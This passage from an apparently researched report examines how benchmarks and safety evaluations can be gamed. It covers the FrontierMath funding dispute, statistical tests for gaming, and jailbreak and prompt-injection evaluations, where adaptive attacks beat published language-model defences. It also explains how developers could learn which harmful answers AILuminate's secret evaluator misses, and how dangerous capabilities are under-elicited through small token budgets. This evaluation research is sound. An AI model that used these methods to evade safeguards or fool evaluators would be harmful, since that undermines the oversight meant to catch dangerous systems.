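OpenAI checks the leading entries over time, rather than verifying every entry automatically, and may disqualify any that it cannot reproduce. Anyone can challenge an entry on its public submission page, which also has the code and logs. Outsiders can therefore follow a dispute that MLPerf would keep confidential, but they can't see the runs that an entrant never submitted.

The contest also encourages "aggressive, creative evaluation strategies", so OpenAI may welcome an unexpected way of using the ten minutes of scoring time. The same method could count as a breakthrough in this contest but as gaming in one meant to compare the underlying models. OpenAI reserves the right to disqualify runs that go against the spirit of the challenge, much as AlgoPerf leaves unclear cases to a jury.

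### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI had funded the benchmark, both organisations had agreed to keep the funding secret until the launch, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

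Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that it should have been more open, especially with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, said OpenAI had access to much of the material but had supported keeping a separate held-out set that it could not see. By his account, both organizations had taken some precautions against training on the test.

OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark, but the version it released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. The released model differed from the announced one, and the two tests used different amounts of computing power and different sets of problems, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

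Branford and Kraft conclude that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. That criticism is fair, since readers in December could not take OpenAI's access into account. But access alone does not show that OpenAI cheated, and nothing in the public accounts shows that it broke its promise.

### A statistical search for gaming

If gaming were common, developers' models should do better on the benchmarks that developers advertise than on those they ignore. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for this pattern in December 2025. They fitted a model that places AI systems and benchmarks on a common scale. System $m$ has capability $C_m$, benchmark $b$ has difficulty $D_b$, and the predicted score is

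$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They chose nine such benchmarks and ten others, all created in 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. They used each group to make a separate estimate of each system's capability. The scale has no natural zero, so they placed one benchmark in both groups to link them, and repeated the calculation with different benchmarks as the link.

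On average, estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks. The paper describes this as a sixth of a year's progress, but at its central estimate of 0.55 units a year, the difference is slightly more than a fifth of a year, or about two and a half months.

Ho and colleagues repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two groups at random to test whether chance could explain the gap. On average, random groupings produced a gap at least this large about 22% of the time (mean p = 0.22, range 0.10 to 0.37), so the difference was not statistically significant.

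This result counts against the idea that advertised scores are wildly inflated across the industry, but the test could easily miss smaller effects. If the gaps from random groupings roughly follow a normal distribution, those p-values imply that the observed gap would have needed to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units to be significant. That is four to five and a half months of progress, which is enough to separate competing companies' models.

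The equation also hides any gain that all developers share. Suppose that preparing for a benchmark adds the same amount $g$ to every system's effective capability on it. Then

$$(C_m + g) - D_b = C_m - (D_b - g),$$

so the fitted model treats the benchmark as easier and leaves the capabilities unchanged. If the linking benchmark is one that developers prepared for, its inflated scores enter both groups. The test can therefore detect preparation only if some systems gained more from it than others.

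The definition of "optimized-for" weakens the test further. A company can report a score on a benchmark it did not prepare for, or prepare for a benchmark and not report a disappointing score. Either would make the two groups more alike. Ho and colleagues also favoured systems not heavily optimised for a single benchmark, and left out the many specialised agents built for the coding test SWE-bench Verified. This was sensible for measuring general capability, but it excluded some of the most likely examples of gaming.

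Much of the data came from Epoch AI's own tests under consistent conditions. Developers didn't select those scores, so they can't show how common selective reporting is. Google DeepMind funded the work and employed two of the five researchers. The other three worked at Epoch AI, whose FrontierMath is on the list of advertised benchmarks. The researchers' code is public, so others can repeat the analysis with different definitions.

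The same model did show that companies specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. This could reflect benchmark-specific training, but Anthropic may have built models that are better at programming in general. Branford and Kraft mention a common suspicion that developers choose training examples closely resembling SWE-bench's tasks. Researchers would need new programming tasks in a different style to test this, because a high score on SWE-bench Verified fits both explanations.

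### Hidden layouts in robotics

Recent robotics leaderboards check for overfitting as entries arrive. A robot in a simulator might learn to pick up a cup only where the public test places it, so benchmark owners also run entries on hidden object layouts. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks systems mainly on public layouts and uses the hidden ones as a consistency check. To appear on the verified leaderboard, developers must also release the tested model, its code and videos of the evaluation. No company may fund or help run the official tests.

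*RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests each submission on a new set of hidden layouts as well as on the fixed set used for the official score. If a system does much worse on the new layouts, the organisers may keep it off the leaderboard. Human reviewers also look for tricks and for access to forbidden information. Because the hidden layouts change each time, a developer can't learn much about the next set by submitting repeatedly, which addresses the feedback problem that Blum and Hardt studied.

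The effect of these precautions is unknown. Yin and colleagues state that they have yet to measure how well the safeguards work or to assess the size of gap that should trigger action. Noise makes that threshold hard to choose. In their study of robot-control models, the precision category had 40 test episodes. If each episode were a simple success or failure with even odds, the difference between two independent sets of 40 would have a standard deviation of

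$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.25 / 40} \approx 0.11,$$

or 11 percentage points. A strict threshold would reject honest entries, while a lenient one would let considerable overfitting through. (The actual scores give partial credit, so the real noise may differ.)

The hidden layouts in RoboColiseum also follow the same intended distribution as the public ones. They should catch a system that has memorised where the cup stands, but not one that has practised intensively on the benchmark's cups, bowls and other objects and can't handle anything else. The organisers could measure how well the hidden layouts detect memorisation by deliberately training some systems on the official layouts and counting how many are caught. They would need unfamiliar tasks to detect narrow practice on the benchmark's tasks.

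### Why the cases cannot give a rate

It is tempting to count the known cases and divide by the number of benchmark entries. The result would depend heavily on how many cases stay hidden. If developers submit $N$ entries, game a share $g$ of them, and outsiders detect a share $d$ of the gamed ones, the expected number of recorded cases is

$$N \times g \times d.$$

If outsiders found ten gamed entries among 1,000 and had caught every case, the true share of gamed entries would be 1%. If they had caught only one case in 20, it would be 20%. Nobody knows $d$, the share of cases that outsiders catch, for any of these benchmarks.

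Detection also depends on what a benchmark makes public. SPEC lists the compiler version and flags for every result, so once it had identified the problem, it could find thousands of affected entries. Outsiders can't search the Arena's leaderboard for variants that a company tested but never released. A benchmark with good records may therefore appear to have more gaming than one with poor records. Famous companies also attract more scrutiny from rivals and journalists than small ones.

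The number of cases also depends on what is counted. The SPEC affair involved more than 2,600 results from many server makers, but they all trace back to one optimisation in one company's compiler. It could therefore count as a mass violation if each result is counted, or as a single case if only the decision behind them is. Meta's private tests could count as 27 attempts, as one case, or as none because the Arena allowed them.

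Tom's Hardware recalls that in 2003 critics accused Nvidia of adjusting its graphics driver to score better on the benchmark 3DMark, and that in 2010 Nvidia accused AMD of sacrificing image quality for speed. Counting such accusations as exploitation would include some honest engineering, but counting only formal rulings would miss most practices that the rules permit. Branford and Kraft concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove. Yet they write that well-resourced institutions do not hesitate to use benchmarks for their own ends, a general claim that the few cases they cite can't support.

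A benchmark owner could estimate how often developers exploit the rules by choosing entries at random and investigating each one thoroughly, whether or not anyone had complained. Repeating the measurement, as MLPerf's auditors do, would not be enough, because Intel's compiler and a lucky random seed would both pass. The investigators would need the training data, the discarded runs and the internal messages explaining the developer's choices. Owners could require this access for entry, but companies might then stay away, especially those with the most to hide.

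## Safety tests that fix the prompts or the attack

A safety test measures how a system behaves when somebody tries to misuse it, whereas the benchmarks in those cases measured speed or ability. In the simplest kind, testers send a chatbot requests it should refuse, such as for help with fraud, and count how often it complies. Other tests add an attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's interests.

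Two systems' results are comparable only if both faced the same test. A chatbot that refuses 99% of harmful requests may be very safe, or its developer may have chosen requests that any chatbot would refuse. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed earlier papers on automated attacks and found at least nine different test set-ups, with little overlap in the methods compared. MLCommons (2026) similarly complains that organisations test jailbreaks with different, often unstated collections of attacks and struggle to justify their coverage to auditors and regulators.

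A fixed test solves this problem, but developers then know what to prepare for, so a system may pass without being safe. Image classifier researchers faced this difficulty years before chatbots were common.

### AutoAttack and the image defences

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The test's rules limit the change, for instance to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly under attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that stronger or better-adapted attacks had broken most of the defences proposed in the preceding years, so it was hard to tell which new defences to trust.

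Researchers usually tested their own defences, mostly with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the image in a direction that increases the classifier's error. Whoever runs PGD chooses the step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack and makes the defence look strong. Poor tuning therefore helped these researchers, whether or not they intended it, although it normally hurts benchmark entrants.

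Some classifiers also resisted PGD for a purely numerical reason. A classifier turns its raw outputs $z_i$, one for each possible label, into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

PGD usually tries to increase $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. Multiplying all the raw outputs by 1,000 doesn't change which is largest, so the classifier labels every image as before. But $p_y$ becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published classifier with this problem and divided its outputs by a constant. This kept its labels the same but made the measured robust accuracy much more realistic.

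Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with settings fixed in advance. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a measure of error that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds. The variety matters because each attack can fail badly alone. On one classifier, the first attack left accuracy at 89%, while two of the others reduced it to zero.

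Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers whose output involved no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight of those. The robust accuracy of one defence for handwritten digits fell from 64% to zero. In the exception, the original paper's figure was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's, but it came from an attack that needed far more computation.

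The corrections also changed the ranking. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a 2020 defence fell from a reported 69% to 36% under AutoAttack, while a well-known method from 2018 fell from 47% to 44%. Still, 35 of the 49 classifiers lost 10 points or less.

Fixed settings did not suit every defence. Croce and Hein also tested nine classifiers that add randomness to their answers, and the scores of seven fell by more than 10 points. For three of the nine, they had to adapt AutoAttack by averaging the gradient over 20 calculations and leaving out at least one of the four attacks. Without those changes, the randomness might have hidden some of the weakness.

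AutoAttack also had the advantage of being new in 2020, so nobody had designed a defence to pass it. Croce and Hein presented it as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack. The RobustBench leaderboard follows the same idea. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences and gave two figures for each: the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy under any known attack. If the second figure is lower, the first overstates the defence's robustness.

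### Language-model defences against adaptive attacks

Many researchers who moved on to language models went back to weaker tests. They often reused a fixed list of old attack prompts, or ran a general-purpose automated attack without adjusting it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

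Two of these defences change the prompt to emphasise the user's request. Fixed attacks from a standard set succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that could adapt succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96% with adaptive attacks. Of four filters that try to detect attacks, the most resistant let 71% through.

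The attack on one defence, MELON, succeeded 76% of the time when it had no information about the defence and 95% when it used full knowledge of the design. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped only a little.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and, for the filters, let the attack see how suspicious the filter rated each attempt, so these rates don't mean that nine out of ten ordinary attempts would work. They tested whether a defence could be beaten at all and did not measure how hard it was. They also chose which 12 defences to test, so the results can't give a failure rate for defences in general. They accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. But the near-zero figures in the original papers were a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

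An automated adaptive attack isn't a complete test either. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat the paper's attacks as a new target, since resisting them is "necessary but not sufficient" for robustness.

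### HarmBench's fixed settings

HarmBench, from February 2024, fixes a different part of the test. It has a standard list of 510 harmful behaviours, such as writing a personalised message with false claims about an election, and a standard way to produce and grade the model's answers. Researchers may use any attack. For a behaviour $y$ and test prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the attack success rate is

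$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer, cut off after $T$ tokens, and $c$ is 1 if a classifier judges that the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

Earlier papers had not standardised the cut-off $T$. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choice of $T$ alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30% under an older grading method, which searched the answer for set phrases. If the grader looks for typical words of refusal, for example, a short cut-off may remove a refusal that comes late in the answer. Two papers could therefore have reported very different results for the same attack on the same model. HarmBench fixes $T$ at 512 and uses a grading method that is less sensitive to length, but an answer that becomes harmful only after 512 tokens counts as safe.

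Both attackers and defenders benefit from fooling the grader, so Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate classifiers on three tricky kinds of answer: refusals followed by compliance, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many classifiers from earlier work made mistakes on these. Several earlier papers had also scored an attack with the same metric that the attack was optimising, which Mazeika and colleagues say can lead to substantial gaming.

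HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for development and forbids tuning attacks or defences on the other 410, or on behaviours with the same meaning. But the full list is public, so the rule depends on researchers' honesty. Even if they follow it, a low score holds only for the attacks they tried. Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench to test Circuit Breakers, another defence that trains the model against attacks, and their adaptive attack succeeded every time.

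### AILuminate's prompts, evaluator and grades

MLCommons keeps secret the official prompts for AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the makers of an earlier version identified ways it could give people a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on version 1.0.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the MLCommons safety benchmark, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. Three contractors supplied new prompts, and MLCommons randomly drew a practice set and an official set from them. Each set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category. Some prompts imitate users who ask directly and others imitate users who try a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a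 safety researcher, but none imitate expert attackers.

Developers can choose among four tests, which MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists:

| Test | Prompts | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Demo | A public 10% of the practice set | Open model |
| Offline practice | The full practice set | Open model |
| Online practice | A random sample of about half the benchmark's prompts | Secret evaluator |
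| Official | The full hidden set | Secret evaluator |

The evaluator is a group of language models that jointly decide whether an answer violates the benchmark's standard. MLCommons keeps the evaluator's design secret because a developer could otherwise build it into a product as a filter that blocks every answer the evaluator considers harmful. The product would then get a perfect score while still giving the harmful answers that the evaluator misses.

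After the official test, a developer receives only a report of grades, not the prompts that its system failed. The grades compare the system's percentage of violating answers with that of a reference, the worse of the two safest small open models. A system gets "Good" if its percentage is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's, and "Excellent" if its percentage is no more than 0.1%, or 12 violations in 12,000 answers.

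A system can therefore get a "Good" despite many violations. For a related jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* puts the boundaries of that grade at 7.7% and 23.1%, so a system could violate the standard in more than one answer out of five and still get a "Good". The true figure may be lower, because MLCommons designed the evaluator to miss few harmful answers, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. The same errors make "Excellent" hard to reach. If the evaluator wrongly flagged one safe answer in 500, a flawless system would be given about 24 violations and miss the top grade.

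MLCommons also requires the advertised product to have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one tested. Developers may not study the hazard categories and tune a system to refuse those topics selectively. A violation, even an accidental one, can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid companies from publishing practice results or comparing grades from different versions or languages. A company that advertises its overall grade must state the system, language and benchmark version, and when it retrieved the result.

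### Ways to pass without being safe

A chatbot that refuses every request would pass AILuminate, as MLCommons acknowledges, because the benchmark doesn't measure usefulness. This problem is mostly theoretical, since few companies would sell such a chatbot. A more realistic problem is in the specialised advice category, where an answer about medicine, law, money or voting passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer. Human graders are instructed not to check whether the advice is correct, so a developer could improve its grade by adding a standard warning to every such answer without correcting any bad advice.

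Developers could also exploit the online practice test, which uses the secret evaluator and shows them how it classifies individual answers. A developer could collect these results and learn which harmful answers the evaluator tends to accept. Hiding the prompts would not prevent this, because the same evaluator grades the official test. Ghosh and colleagues list a strict limit on the number of evaluations per developer among the possible safeguards, but mark it as not adopted.

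The prompts are also hard to keep hidden from the companies under test. When MLCommons tests a commercial chatbot online, it may have to send the official prompts to the developer's servers. It asks companies not to record them, and it can swap in reserve prompts to look for overfitting. Reserve prompts from the same pool should expose a system that has memorised the official ones, but they would miss one that has learned to handle this style of prompt and little else, like Birch's model with its imitation arithmetic questions.

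A better grade could bring a company sales, because Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade partly for nontechnical people who need a yes-or-no answer about whether to buy or release a system. MLCommons believes that companies have little or no long-term incentive to cheat, but that seems optimistic.

### What happens on new prompts

The clearest sign of overfitting to public safety prompts comes from guard models, which screen requests or answers for a chatbot. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested them on 1,300 prompts from public data sets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, with 91.0% correct, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right.

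Chance can't explain a gap of 57 points, since the 95% margin of error with 145 prompts is about 8 points. But the new prompts hid the harm in context, while the public ones were openly harmful, so a guard model that had never seen either set might also have done worse on the new ones. To separate this explanation from earlier exposure to the public prompts, researchers could write new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones and see how much of the gap remains.

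Publishing a prompt can also make a model look less safe than it is. Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, found that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 violated the safety rule significantly more often on one published prompt and on rewordings of about the same length. They suggest that the models had learned both the rule and a particular response to the familiar wording.

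Neither study tested AILuminate. MLCommons could check for overfitting by publishing each system's scores on the practice, official and reserve prompts side by side. MLCommons says a system should score about the same on the practice and official sets, so a much better practice score would suggest that the developer had trained on the practice prompts, which it advises against.

### Adding known attacks to AILuminate

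Version 1.0 of AILuminate does not test expert attacks, and Ghosh and colleagues expect that an attacker who adapted to a specific model would get substantially more violations. MLCommons has since built a separate jailbreak benchmark, which its description of the AILuminate family still called a draft. The benchmark measures how much worse a system handles harmful requests with publicly known attacks applied than it does without them.

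MLCommons gave 35 of the 39 systems it tested a lower grade under attack than without it. Twenty-nine dropped by one grade and six by two. None got better than "Good" under attack. The four whose grades stayed the same were not necessarily robust, since a system already graded "Poor" could not drop further. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them.

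The baseline uses 1,200 prompts from the public demo set, which developers may have trained on. If they did, a system's baseline would look too good, and its drop under attack would look larger than it should.

The same attacks also may not be equally strong against every system. In a preliminary study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval found that techniques that worked on one model were often less effective on others, and that fewer than five rounds of adjustment could raise prompts' effectiveness from 8% to 78%. A model may therefore rank well because the fixed attacks happen to miss its weak points, much as a common harness can suit one model better than another.

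A fixed format can mislead in a similar way. AILuminate and HarmBench both use a single message and a single answer, while a real user can keep trying. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared attack success rates for single messages and longer conversations. The difference ranged from −34.74 points for Amazon's Nova Lite to +55.25 points for Gemini 3 Pro. Because the difference can go in either direction, testers can't correct a single-message result by adding a fixed amount to account for persistence.

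The methodology that MLCommons published in February 2026 classifies jailbreaks by how they work, assigns each one to exactly one category and requires testers to document how they generate variants. An auditor can then see which kinds of attack a test covered and reproduce the test, which should make gaps easier to find. But developers can also prepare for attacks that testers can regenerate exactly, so MLCommons plans to revise the categories as new attacks appear.

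### A minimum test or a certificate

A fixed attack can serve as a minimum that every defence must pass or as a certificate that a defence is safe. It is much better suited to the first use. Let $A$ be all the attacks that the test's rules allow, and let $T$ be the smaller set that testers actually run. If an image counts as safe only when no attack in the set succeeds, the shares of safe images satisfy

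$$R_A \le R_T.$$

Adding attacks can lower measured robustness but never raise it. A defence that scores 20% on AutoAttack therefore has a true robust accuracy of at most 20%, however its creators tuned it, but one that scores 90% might have a true robust accuracy of zero.

A certificate would need a guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy, and mathematicians can prove one for some image classifiers. Croce and Hein report that the most robust digit classifier in their comparison had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 93.96%, so no future attack within the permitted size of change could lower it by more than another 0.64 points. In 2020, such provable defences were not yet competitive on harder images with larger changes.

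Nobody can offer a similar proof for a chatbot's safeguards. The image test precisely limits how far each pixel may change, but a user can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, and no formula separates those requests from harmless ones. Nasr and colleagues say that an empirical test can show at most that testers tried hard to break the safeguards and could not. That result is stronger evidence if the testers had plenty of time, knew the design and were free to change their approach.

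Even as a minimum, a chatbot test is less conclusive than AutoAttack. Anyone can check that a classifier has mislabelled a picture, but a program usually judges whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and it makes mistakes. AILuminate's evaluator errs towards flagging safe answers as harmful, so a poor grade may partly reflect the evaluator's mistakes. Comparing the chatbot with reference models graded by the same evaluator reduces this problem. Nasr and colleagues dealt with grading mistakes by checking every successful attack by hand.

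MLCommons describes "Good" as the minimum acceptable level for a general-purpose chatbot and states that no grade guarantees safety. A buyer can reasonably use the grade to reject a chatbot that does much worse than small open models on plain harmful requests. But a "Very Good" grade doesn't show that the chatbot can resist a skilled attacker, because the official safety test doesn't include one.

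Testers can also measure how much effort it takes to break a system, instead of whether it withstands a set attack. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks models by what it costs to reliably bypass their safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The measured cost is again only an upper limit, because somebody may later find a cheaper attack. But a developer can compare it with what a likely attacker could afford, which isn't possible with a pass or a letter grade.

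## Dangerous-capability tests that limit elicitation

Strong safeguards cost money and hinder honest customers, so developers reserve the strictest ones for models that could do serious harm. They identify those models by testing for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping somebody make a biological weapon, so they may not want a model to score high.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the link explicit. Anthropic could release a model with its standard protections if the model's abilities were far enough below certain thresholds, but it needed stricter safeguards before releasing a model that had passed one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had also promised since the policy's first version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't have adequate safeguards ready in time.

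A limit on tuning can therefore spare a developer these costs, even if nobody intends to mislead. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and it extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six so that its teams would not have to rush elicitation. The lapse looks more hasty than deliberate, but an outsider who saw only the scores could not have known about it.

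### A threshold missed on a small budget

Suppose an invented firm, Cedar, promises to add costly safeguards if its model solves at least 30% of 100 hacking tasks. Cedar stops each attempt after 2 million tokens. The model's true success rate, in percent, depends on the budget $B$, in millions of tokens:

$$s(B) = 10 + 5\log_2(B/2).$$

Each doubling of the token budget adds 5 percentage points to the model's solve rate. The model solves 10% of the tasks with 2 million tokens, 30% with 32 million and about 33% with 50 million.

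Cedar reports 10%. With one attempt per task, the usual 95% margin of error is about 6 points. This margin accounts only for random variation at 2 million tokens, although it makes the model seem safely below the threshold. Adding more tasks would make Cedar more certain of the 10% without giving it any information about the 33%.

The numbers are realistic. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar illustration in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, in which a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. In AISI's own tests, an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. At that price, Cedar could try every task five times for $5,000, which is probably far less than the safeguards would cost.

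### Gains from larger token budgets

AISI and the company Irregular looked for this effect in March 2026 by running older and newer models on their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Such long histories don't fit in a model's context window, so both used tools that condensed the earlier parts. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely and can't fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

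In July, AISI expressed the gap as a change in time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap stops models on the longest ones first. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

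The cap also affects how fast the danger seems to grow, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The cap understated the pace even though it was the same for every model.

Attackers don't need technical skill to get these gains; they would mainly have to pay for more tokens. When AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

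Outside hacking, the results are mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with the same simple harness. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level that testers commonly use, or above the top of the range where that level varies.

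| Benchmark | Common budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

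The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models. Token budgets still matter on the two software tests, despite the small gains there. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on those tests by about 25%, and testers who already allow 7 or 16 million tokens get most of that improvement. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual small budget.

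### Retries, harnesses and fine-tuning

An attacker who fails can try again, so a test that allows only one answer may be too strict. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a run and counted the run as a success if any of them was right. This raised scores by between 6.4 points (on FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (on Humanity's Last Exam) compared with counting only the first answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it didn't.

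This is a form of best-of-K selection, which makes commercial scores misleading but is legitimate in a dangerous-capability test if the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, but someone who gets a dozen different answers to a biology question may not know which to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

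For a hacker, even a low success rate can be enough. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking in on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

At $10 an attempt, a success costs $200 on average. A test that allows one attempt would report only the 5%.

A better harness doesn't always help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had measured time horizons with its own general-purpose harnesses, and critics suspected that the models would perform better in the companies' coding products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two kinds of harness on METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. GPT-5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each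 step and carries out the one it rates highest.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex was significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR then raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

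This is good evidence that a limited test doesn't always miss much. It fits the results on software benchmarks, because 8 million tokens was already a generous budget. But METR tested only two models, and its versions of the products were somewhat rough. The scoring code marked some correct answers wrong because of stray spaces or line breaks, until a researcher inspected the failures and rescored them. A small fault like that can also cause under-elicitation, and a developer who is pleased with a low score has less reason to look for it.

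None of these experiments changed a model's weights, so the measured gaps exclude any gains from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can matter, as Wang and Heckel found with a small medical model, and attackers can fine-tune any model whose weights are public or stolen. Prompt differences can also matter, but AISI and METR did not isolate their effect on dangerous tasks.

### What official codes and company policies require

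The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises this requirement, which is in Appendix 3.2. Companies' elicitation efforts must match what potential misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. For example, companies can adjust the computing allowed during the test, the harness, the tools and the prompts, and can fine-tune the model.

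Cedar would struggle to justify its 2-million-token limit under this standard if criminals could easily afford 50 million. But the summary gives no minimum budget, and "state-of-the-art" is open to interpretation. Signing is also voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they meet the underlying law, which the European Commission could enforce from August 2026 by demanding information or access to models, or by ordering recalls.

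According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, Appendix 3.5 also requires independent outside evaluators. A developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified one, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark results help establish that similarity. A developer that under-elicits its model might therefore use the low scores to avoid the outside test most likely to show that they are too low.

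Company policies are less specific. The four main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) don't prescribe particular elicitation methods. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are risky, and to publish what it finds in regular risk reports. Since February 2026, its policy has relied less on fixed safety levels and more on written arguments. Low scores are still useful to Anthropic, because it expects early arguments that a model won't carry out sabotage to depend heavily on the model's limited abilities.

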